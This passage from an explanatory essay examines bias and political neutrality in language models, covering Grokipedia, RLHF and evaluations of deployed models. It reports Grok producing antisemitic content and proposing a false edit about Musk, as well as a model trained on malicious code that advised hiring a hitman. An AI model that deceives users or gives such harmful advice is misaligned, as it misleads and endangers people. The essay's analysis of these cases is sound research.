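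These studies can't show whether Grok removed errors, which was the point of the plan. Yasseri and Mohammadi's earlier preprint, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), notes that its methods don't assess factual accuracy or selective omission. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked the articles about himself and found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600, which were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. He attributed only seven of the errors to pure invention. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Two articles can't establish an error rate for an encyclopedia, but they give little reason to think Grok was ready to correct the whole of human knowledge.

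### Changes to the corrector

A reference that a model writes also depends on the instructions the model is following. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to The Decoder, xAI confirmed the change and said it was unauthorised. In May, after another change that xAI called unauthorised, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects.

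In July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was producing what DW describes as antisemitic tropes and praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and blamed a software update that had brought back old ones, so the new instruction may not have been the main cause. Still, telling the model to keep to well-substantiated claims didn't ensure that it would.

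If a chatbot writes an encyclopedia while following a bad instruction, deleting the instruction improves its next answer, but the effects may remain in many articles, where readers can't trace them to their source. If xAI then trains the next Grok on those articles, the instruction could shape a model that never received it. DW reports that, according to xAI, Grok does all of Grokipedia's fact-checking, so no second checker would catch the problem.

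Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides on them and also proposes its own. On January 31, 2026, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned Musk, although the batch released the day before had done so several times, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions on suggestions after late April and 13,002 suggestions waiting. One of the missing facts was easy to verify: SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. The public log had also become unreliable, showing some accepted edits as rejected. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

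Such gaps can spread to other AI systems. DiResta and Robertson refer to a March 2026 count that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in those systems' answers, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

### True statements still have to be chosen

Even if xAI or anyone else fixed all of this and produced a body of text with no false sentences, the main objection to the reference view would still apply. Someone would have to choose which true sentences to include and how often.

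A base model learns to match its corpus, so the frequency of statements matters even when all of them are true. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 true sentences about a governor, 800 about successes and 200 about failures. A model that matches it will mention successes four times as often as failures. If the numbers are reversed, it will mention failures four times as often, and neither corpus contains an error. A developer who knows which sentences are false can give them a weight of zero, but still has to decide how to divide the weight among the true ones.

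Real encyclopedias face the same choice. *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025) compares two pages on medical treatment of transgender people. Grokipedia described the evidence for it as "limited and of low quality", while Wikipedia said that scientific understanding of the subject had existed for decades. The two statements don't contradict each other, and one could find both defensible and still expect readers of the two pages to come away with different views. Human editors face this choice too. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's biography, but complains that it gives too much space to trivial events, omits larger ones and contains no criticism.

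Defenders of the reference view can reply that a reference needn't be complete if it is public and people can correct it. Critics can point out what is missing, and somebody can add it. Mohammadi and Yasseri similarly argue in Wikipedia's favour that its openness makes bias "visible and contestable". On this view, Grokipedia's trouble comes from how xAI runs it and is only weak evidence against references in general.

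The reply works well for a missing fact that anyone can verify, like the SpaceX share sale, but less well for emphasis. Even if editors add every omitted truth to an article, something still has to come first, and some things still get more space than others. Grokipedia's biography of Adair, for example, explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Correction also depends on who takes part, because an omission stays if no participant notices it. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human edit requests that DiResta and Robertson counted on Grokipedia, and Vlahos and colleagues cite research finding that Wikipedia's editors are predominantly Western, young, white and male.

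Whether developers consult the reference or train on it also matters. A reader who distrusts a Wikipedia article can look up the arguments behind it and the versions that editors rejected. A model trained on the article passes on its emphasis without that history. Training for truthfulness can also shift a model's political slant, so developers can't assume that it affects only factual accuracy.

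The modest form of the view in *Truthful AI* avoids much of this. An incomplete reference is enough to show that a model has added women to the signers of the Declaration of Independence, and a regulator or a panel of fact-checkers could act on that without settling what a perfect history would contain. For the selective answer about Taiwan, a reference could help critics by listing the true statements the model left out, but they would need a rule for weighting facts to say which of those statements belonged in the answer. Wikipedia's rule is to weight material in proportion to its coverage in reliable sources. Someone who weighted facts by how many people they affect, or by how many people dispute them, would write a different article from the same true statements.

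## The view that every correction puts other values in

The replacement view holds that a developer who debiases a model replaces one set of values with another and calls the result neutral. On this view, every correction involves a choice like the one made in weighting true statements. Whoever picks the weighting rule decides what readers will hear most about, and the truth of the statements doesn't determine which rule is right.

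Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of this view in *From Bias to Positionality*. Like Kelly, they treat bias as relative to a standard, which people often leave unstated. A law against discrimination can supply the missing standard when software decides who gets a loan, but usually nothing does when somebody asks a chatbot for a story or marriage advice. Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore describe shaping a model as taking a position rather than removing a defect.

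Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of websites that require users to register under their real names. Suppose the name-checking software wrongly rejects Indonesian names more often than English ones, and the company evens out the error rates. The company has still decided that users need a real name, what counts as one, and who may judge. Murray-Rust and colleagues want companies to state such positions openly so that others can contest them. One can agree with this and still think that some positions are better informed than others, and evening out the error rates would still help the Indonesian users.

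### Three facts about nurses

Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) that harmful biases follow from the way language models learn, so developers can't fix them as they would fix a bug.

He first defines bias in a harmless sense, as the extent to which a system follows its prior leanings instead of responding to the case in front of it. Bias becomes harmful when the system relies on information that it would be wrong to use. To measure this, one can compare the system's behaviour with and without that information:

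D( P(o | r_f) ‖ P(o | r_n) )

Here o is the output, r_f is everything the system takes from its input, and r_n is the same with the unacceptable information removed. D, the relative entropy, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose a lending program approves an applicant with probability 0.6 when it knows her sex and 0.7 when it doesn't. If lenders shouldn't use an applicant's sex, the gap between these probabilities is a harmful bias. (Resnik's printed formula takes the inverse of D, which would make harmful bias greatest when the forbidden information made no difference. This looks like a slip carried over from his formula for bias in general, where the inverse makes sense.)

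To use the formula, someone has to specify which information is unacceptable. Resnik accepts this and says that the idea of harm is closely tied to norms.

He then asks what a language model is a model of. In the technical sense, a language is a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a model is good to the extent that its distribution matches that one. Nobody knows the true distribution, so a huge sample of human writing stands in for it. To match that sample well, the model has to learn regularities behind the words, including grammar, everyday physics, and the stereotypes of the people who wrote the text.

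A model learns some associations indirectly. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae rarely appear together, but both often appear near "outnumbered", so a model can connect a Paris uprising with an ancient Greek battle. For the same reason, deleting every sentence that links women with nursing might not remove the association.

Resnik's main example is three statements about nurses, all of which he takes to be true in the United States today: nurses are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two are only facts about the present. Nobody is wronged if a person or a program uses blue clothing to guess who is a nurse, but at a party it would often be wrong to guess from a guest's dress that she, rather than one of the men in suits, is the nurse.

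Pretraining doesn't distinguish stereotypes from harmless patterns. In a hypothetical corpus, 90% of sentences about a nurse might use "she", and 90% of those about a nurse's work clothes might mention blue. Training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. In both cases the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model predicts 90%, whereas a model that predicted 50% would average 0.69. Only the pronoun prediction is likely to be unfair to anyone, but a developer who wants the model to treat the two differently needs a standard that doesn't come from word frequencies.

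### Objections to the nurse example

When the blog Language Log discussed a draft of the paper in 2024, a reader objected that the inference about nurses is perfectly reasonable. He cited British figures showing that 91% of nurses and midwives are women and that male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one, so a woman at a party of nurses and surgeons is probably a nurse. In the comments on the post, *Stochastic parrots extended*, Resnik agreed that claims about what is likely are subtler than claims about what is true of an individual. He gave a different example, in which a bank refuses someone a loan solely because members of their group default more often. The bank used P(default | group) when it could have used P(default | group, income, savings, payment history), so it treated the group as the only thing that matters.

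The bank's mistake is partly statistical, because it threw away useful information. A fuller calculation would be more accurate and fairer to the applicant. But suppose membership of the group still predicts default after the bank has considered everything else. Using it would then make the prediction more accurate but violate a norm against discrimination. Another reader asked why it is acceptable to judge by some groups, such as people who wear blue to work, and not by others. That question can't be answered with statistics about default, so Resnik's argument still holds on this point.

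Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, doubts an earlier step in the argument, the claim that models can't distinguish between what a word's meaning implies and what is only statistically common. "That's not so clear to me," he says. He gives no argument, but one is easy to supply. A large corpus contains dictionaries, as well as complaints from female doctors whom patients took for nurses. A model that predicts such text well probably has to track the difference between meaning and frequency to some extent.

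Resnik concedes that models can describe the difference when asked, and that he has not proved they fail to represent it internally. But he argues that a model's answers to direct questions are weak evidence of what drives its other behaviour, and cites covert racial prejudice that remained after post-training. His argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove his claim that models have "no basis" for telling the three statements apart.

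Even if Downes is right that a model can distinguish exactly which generalisations people find objectionable, pretraining still rewards it for predicting "she" as often as the word appears in the corpus. Somebody has to decide whose objections count and train or instruct the model to use that distinction. Downes's doubt therefore weakens Resnik's claim about what models can represent, but not the broader claim that corrections require values.

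Resnik also grants that his conclusion depends on how developers build models today. He assumes a general-purpose model trained on an enormous and largely unselected sample of text, and allows that carefully selected text might produce less bias. Developers already select more than he assumes, as the filtering for Olmo 3 shows. This makes any particular harmful bias less inevitable than Resnik's title implies, though whoever selects the text brings their own judgment to it. He would prefer to redesign models so that they represent a word's stable meaning separately from its passing associations, so he doesn't think the problem is unfixable.

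### What RLHF changes and what it keeps

Developers usually try to correct harmful answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Resnik's view, this "replaces one set of under-characterized biases" with another. The old biases came from the writing of an enormous number of people, while the new ones come from far fewer raters, whom the developer chooses and instructs. One early project told its raters to watch for "abusive, threatening, or offensive language", but people disagree about what is offensive. Norms also change. Resnik notes that wearing glasses carried a stigma during the Great Depression, and a model trained on ratings from that time would have kept the stigma until somebody retrained it.

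Involving fewer people is sometimes an advantage. A few cardiologists are a better guide than millions of web pages to whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A developer can also publish the instructions it gave its raters, whereas the millions of people whose writing is in the corpus never wrote down their criteria. The objection is much stronger when the raters have only their opinions to go on, as with what counts as offensive, because a small group's opinions can then change the answers of a model that millions of people use.

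RLHF also doesn't replace the old model outright. In its standard form, developers look for the model that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D( π_new ‖ π_start )

where x is a request, y is an answer and r is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the new model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Resnik cites a warning that without it, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to earn a high score. It also protects the grammar, knowledge and reasoning that the developer has already spent so much money on.

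The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in the exact solution to this problem:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores B one point higher than A.

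| Weight of the penalty (β) | Answer A after RLHF | Answer B after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |

With a heavy penalty, the model still usually gives the answer that the raters liked less. If the reward model scores two answers equally, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Training therefore leaves in place any bias that the raters didn't notice or weren't asked about.

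Real training only approximates this solution. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so changing some answers can unintentionally change others. Resnik describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write malicious code, and the models then gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to software. One suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

As Resnik's own discussion of the penalty shows, RLHF combines the tendencies of the starting model with those of the raters, in proportions that depend partly on β. "Replaces" is therefore the wrong word for what RLHF does. It makes answer B more common but does not remove the values in the corpus.

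### The political centre and silence

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a developer worried about political slant cannot avoid choosing values by aiming for the centre or by having the model say nothing. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and moderate views are political viewpoints too. If one party wants to double the defence budget and another wants to halve it, a model that recommends leaving it unchanged favours the view of people who like the present budget.

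People who hold this view argue that when a chatbot declines to answer, it favours whichever side is already stronger. Suppose a worker asks whether her employer may withhold her overtime pay, and the chatbot declines because labour law is a political subject. The refusal leaves her without an answer but does not hurt her employer, who has a lawyer. They add that the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody puts first.

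The argument about the centre applies to a model that recommends the midpoint. It is weaker against a model that explains each party's case and recommends nothing, although somebody still has to decide which parties to include.

The argument about silence depends on judging neutrality by its effects. When a referee enforces the same rules on a strong team and a weak one, the strong team usually wins, but few people would call the referee biased. A chatbot that declined all questions about employment law, from employers and workers alike, would be neutral in the same sense, even though its refusals would affect one group more than the other. People have long disagreed about whether equal treatment or equal results matters more, and a developer can't design the chatbot's policy without taking a side. Fisher and colleagues are therefore right that the design involves values, although their claim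 that neutrality is "impossible" is true only for some meanings of the word.

Their technical arguments are weaker. They note that training data and human ratings may be slanted and that nobody has yet removed bias completely, but this describes only current methods. They also point out that models answer partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still lean one way in a particular answer, though in statistics this is imprecision rather than bias.

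Despite their paper's title, Fisher and colleagues think it is worth trying to make AI more neutral. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight techniques for getting closer to it.

### Values inside the method

The question of values extends beyond politics to the learning method itself. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could build a value-free learning program. Johnson starts from the premise that every learner needs an inductive bias. Defenders of value-free science reply that one can keep to assumptions that serve the truth, such as a preference for theories that are accurate, simple and consistent with existing knowledge.

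Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, answers that these preferences can bring in social values too. In 1992 US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Two decades later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, which left many of them unfit to drive the next morning. In Johnson's account, the original researchers had treated the male body as the standard because assuming one kind of body makes a theory simpler.

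Johnson also argues that, because no finite evidence makes a prediction certain, somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that recognises human shapes 75% of the time may be good enough to switch on the lights in an office, but not to keep a driverless car from hitting pedestrians.

The same applies to a chatbot when a user describes a mole. Let p be the probability that the mole is cancerous, and suppose that missing a cancer is m times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. The chatbot should recommend a visit whenever p × m > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + m). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Medical records can help estimate p, but m depends on how much people care about each outcome.

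One reply is that the program should only report probabilities and leave the decision to people. Johnson notes that people tend to defer to such numbers, as judges do with scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and that most programs exist to classify and decide. A base language model does produce only probabilities, but they are probabilities of words, not of cancer. A chatbot has to turn them into a sentence, which either recommends seeing a doctor or doesn't. Even if the sentence only reports a 3% probability of cancer, its wording will be more or less alarming.

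In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that the first of Johnson's arguments reaches its conclusion too quickly. He examines a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits from US mail. Its designers built in the assumption that a shape detector useful in one part of an image will be useful in other parts. They had good reason to think this was true of images, so no social value is needed to explain the choice. However, they also had to choose a formula for measuring errors. The most obvious one, counting the mistakes, didn't work with their training method, so they used another, and accuracy alone didn't determine which. Sterkenburg concludes that such practical choices are inevitable, but that designers can also have real reasons based on truth. He sets aside the argument from the risk of error, which he says philosophers generally consider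 the strongest.

This verdict seems right, and the Ambien case supports it. Social attitudes may well explain why nobody questioned the dose for twenty years, but the assumption that one dose suits everybody was also false. Lowering the dose for women therefore corrected a factual error and not only an attitude.

### Questions that leave the answer open

These arguments apply to some questions far more than others. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, tries to identify which. He conjectures that when the information in a prompt is compatible with more than one answer, no reply can be strictly correct, free of unsupported preferences and decisive all at once.

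In his example, a user asks which of two students should get a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. The choice depends on the weight α that goes to grades, with the rest going to need. Suppose one scores the grades as 0.95 and 0.87, moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1. Then A wins only if

0.95α + 0.5(1 − α) > 0.87α + 1(1 − α)

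which requires α to be above about 0.86. The user never mentioned α, so a chatbot that simply names a student has chosen it for them. It could instead reply that A should win if the scholarship rewards grades and B if it relieves need. The user then supplies the value, at the price of a less decisive answer. Saying that the students are equally deserving would not be a neutral way out, because nothing in the prompt supports that either.

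Venugopal counts an answer as correct only if it follows from the information supplied, so his conclusion is close to being true by definition. The definition is still useful for sorting questions. A chatbot can name Paris as the capital of France without any hidden preference. The conditional reply about the scholarship is much less partial than simply choosing a student, but it still involves selection, because it mentions grades and need but not, say, drawing lots or favouring the first member of a family to go to university.

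### Whether corrections achieve anything

Resnik's nurses, Johnson's argument about mistakes and Venugopal's scholarship together make a strong case that values are unavoidable whenever a model has to act on a generalisation, choose a threshold or settle an open question. The replacement view goes further and holds that a correction *only* exchanges values. That would be true only if a corrected model were no better than the original by any standard that both sides of a dispute accept.

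None of these arguments establishes that, and some of them depend on the opposite. Johnson's argument about mistakes works only if some estimates of p are better supported than others, since otherwise none could be mistaken. Resnik writes that there is "certainly progress" in reducing harmful bias. There are also clear counterexamples. If an image system shows a higher share of male chief executives than its corpus does, correcting it to match the corpus also brings it closer to the share in the workforce and to equal representation. People with opposed politics could also agree that R1's statement about Taiwan didn't answer a question about Nvidia's share price.

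The strong form of the view is right only when the references conflict. For example, better employment statistics won't settle whether pictures of chief executives should match the workforce or an ideal of equal representation. Even then, the conflict alone doesn't show that one reference is as good as another.

Of these authors, Resnik comes closest to arguing that corrections are futile. He compares a model to a balloon and suggests that if a developer squeezes a bias out of one part, it bulges out somewhere else. If this always happened, and the new bias were always as large as the old one, corrections would achieve nothing. But this is a prediction about how trained models behave, and it doesn't follow from the fact that corrections involve values. To test it, researchers have to measure the same model before and after a correction, including for biases the developer wasn't checking for.

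## The view that neutrality comes in degrees and can be measured

On the view that neutrality comes in degrees, researchers can build the scale needed to compare a model before and after a correction, even though no model will ever be perfectly neutral. Joseph Raz, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, wrote in 1986 that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". A mediator who gives one side 55 minutes of an hour and the other side five is less neutral than one who splits the hour 31 to 29, whether or not a perfectly neutral mediator could exist.

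Minutes make a good scale because both sides want more of them. It is less obvious what to count in a chatbot's answer about gun control. One could count the arguments for each side, the readers who find the answer fair, or the differences between what liberal and conservative users receive. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another, so calling it "more neutral" means little without specifying the measure.

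### Eight partial substitutes for neutrality

Fisher and colleagues write each of their eight techniques as a short formula, in which M is a model, x is a user's request and M(x) is the model's answer. Four techniques apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the systems on the market.

| Technique | Applies to | Formal definition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
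| Refusal | Answer | M(x) = ∅ | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Answer | dist(M(x), y*) > k | A related but indirect reply can confuse or frustrate |
| Reasonable pluralism | Answer | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Long answers, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | Answer | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A labelled slant can still sway the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | System | M(x; K) ≈ M(x; L) | No tailoring to the user |
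| Reflective neutrality | System | User Uⱼ gets model Mⱼ | Users hear their own views back |
| System transparency | System | Mᵢ comes with B(i) | Disclosure leaves the slant in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Market | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

In the formula for avoidance, y* is the direct answer the user wanted, dist measures how far apart two answers are in meaning, and k is a minimum distance that someone must set. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might reply that schools serve children between 5 and 18, which is evasive but fairly harmless. If it instead replies that schools currently get 30%, some users may take the figure as a recommendation.

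Reasonable pluralism means presenting all reasonable viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues take the word "reasonable" from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague. They also discuss describing the slant of a single answer or a whole system. For a system, they suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break its slant down by economic and social issues, with separate labels for different countries.

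K and L are two sets of background facts, such as the user's location. A model meets the condition for uniform neutrality if users in Texas and California get equally informative answers about registering to vote. A model that gives everybody the same slanted answer also meets it, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Reflective neutrality is close to the opposite, since the model matches each user's politics, whether conservative or liberal, so a company can't move towards both kinds of neutrality at once.

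Fisher and colleagues also rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. Reflective neutrality and both kinds of transparency fail on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. By that definition, these three techniques help people cope with a slanted model but don't make it more neutral.

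The formulas also don't form a scale. Most are conditions that a model either meets or doesn't, and the two with an adjustable threshold measure something other than neutrality. Two models built by opposing fanatics, for example, would produce a lot of variance without either being neutral. A developer can use the list to find several directions in which to move, but not to measure how far a model has gone.

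### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) comes closer to offering a scale. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, first argues against measuring neutrality by whether talking to a model changes anyone's political views, because people sometimes ought to change their minds. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several models made people of all political leanings up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them. A developer could train a model until this effect disappeared, but the training would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, to stop people from changing their minds when they should.

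Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, Stray argues, because one can deceive people using only true facts. He proposes asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. They don't have to agree with the answer. The most neutral answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides reach together, a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". If a_g(y) is the share of side g that approves of answer y, the rule is to choose the y that maximises

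min over g of a_g(y)

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and a developer surveys both sides about three possible answers. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Average | Level both sides reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the ban and briefly mentions objections | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 60% |
| B: sets out each side's best arguments and evidence | 72% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
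| C: says only that people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Answer B wins. A has the highest average, but it gets there by pleasing supporters at the expense of opponents. C treats the sides exactly equally and satisfies only half of each. (Stray also says that the same percentage of each side should approve, which, taken literally, would rule out B because of its two-point gap. Survey results almost never match exactly, so anyone using the rule has to decide how large a gap to tolerate.)

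The rule gives each side equal weight, regardless of its size. If 90% of residents support the ban, the opinions of the other 10% matter just as much, which protects minorities. But the rule also gives a small, uncompromising group something like a veto. If its members approve only of their own leaflet, every other answer scores close to zero, and the leaflet probably does too once the other side has voted. The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a side.

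A large study suggests that the rule can nevertheless work on ordinary political disputes. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people, who judged AI answers to questions about 20 controversial American issues. The questions came from politically charged Reddit posts. On every issue, some answers won high approval from both sides, even though the sides disagreed strongly about the issue. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Models were also less successful at satisfying both sides when the question itself was politically charged.

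This is a difficulty for the strong replacement view. If a model's default answer pleases mostly one side and a more balanced answer is available, switching to it is a correction that both sides can recognise as an improvement. Aiming for equal approval is still a value judgment, but one that people who disagree about guns or abortion could share. Stray defends it as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

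### How OpenAI and Anthropic define the goal

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how the company wants its models to behave, makes objectivity the default while leaving the user in control. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay and get one. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company divides departures from this standard into five kinds, or axes:

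- user invalidation, or dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- user escalation, or repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- personal political expression, or presenting an opinion as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage, or emphasising one side when there are several legitimate views and the user hasn't asked for only one
- political refusals, or declining a political question without a valid reason.

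OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same across the versions. GPT-5 graded the answers for bias on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, which is roughly what one would expect if neutrality comes in degrees.

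The company also estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in everyday use show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were about politics, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request from a Democratic perspective on healthcare and a matching one from a Republican perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether a model had answered both requests in each pair with similar depth, engagement and evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.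 Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as very small.

Two equally one-sided essays can still get the top score for even-handedness, so Anthropic separately counted how often a model acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic also measured refusal rates, which ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Outside the test, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Claude should also present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude adds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that failing to offer "useful information or perspectives on an issue" is a real downside. This largely rules out refusal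 as an easy way to be neutral. The constitution also warns against manipulation, and suggests that Claude should be suspicious if it is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing to them.

### Tests of deployed models

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked the public to judge the political slant of AI models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions,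 respondents thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left.

Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, so perceived slant depended partly on who was judging. But *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes later results in which even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models. If slant depended entirely on who was judging, we would not expect people to see so much of it in answers that favoured their own side. Democrats, Republicans and independents also all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

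The researchers then told the models to be neutral and repeated the comparison. In this small test, which used judges from both parties, the instruction significantly reduced the slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans.

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to six newer models. It limited each answer to 30 words and had a reporter mark whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

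A company's stated politics are evidently a poor guide to how its model answers. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as having "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post had put each question to each model five times and found the results fairly stable, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that its answers usually have more room for context. That is a fair point about everyday use, but Gemini fit both sides into the same 30 words.

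The third test comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election on September 13, 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 political proposals, mostly from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral, favourable and unfavourable version, which made 24,717 requests in Swedish for each of six models, or 148,302 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the replies on a scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against.

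Given neutral requests, OpenAI's model wrote balanced text most of the time on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine for Grok and 11 for DeepSeek. On 50 of the proposals, most of Grok's replies were wholly in favour. Grok also differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), it averaged +1.2 on making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero.

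Bruinsma and colleagues then measured the distance between each model's positions and those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, though the centre-right Moderates were almost as near to Grok. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents these results as good news about every model except Grok.

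The data support a more cautious conclusion, because the distances between the models and the parties, from 1.45 to 1.92, are about what one would expect from models that don't consistently resemble any party. The voting guides code every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, so a model that scored zero on everything would be one point from a party that mildly agreed and two points from a party that strongly agreed. Such a model would come out closest to whichever party held the mildest views, whatever their direction.

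Some of the requests that Bruinsma and colleagues call neutral are also worded in favour of the proposal. One example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden *should* adopt the euro. This may explain why the five models other than Grok tended to favour both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the law that makes it possible to change one's legal gender (+0.79). A person with settled views would be unlikely to support both. The models were probably, to some extent, arguing for whatever proposal the user gave them. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that support for a proposal as worded doesn't indicate a left or right ideology. They have yet to complete a planned human check of Gemini's sorting.

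### Why the tests disagree

These results look contradictory. In 2026, OpenAI's models were the most slanted in one test and the most balanced in another. Grok has been among the most even-handed models, the most left-wing and the most conservative.

| Test | What the model had to do | Who judged | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Help with matching requests from opposite sides | Claude | 89% for even-handedness | 96% for even-handedness |
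| Hall and co-authors, 2025 | Answer a policy question | The American public | Most slanted in May | Most left-leaning by late summer |
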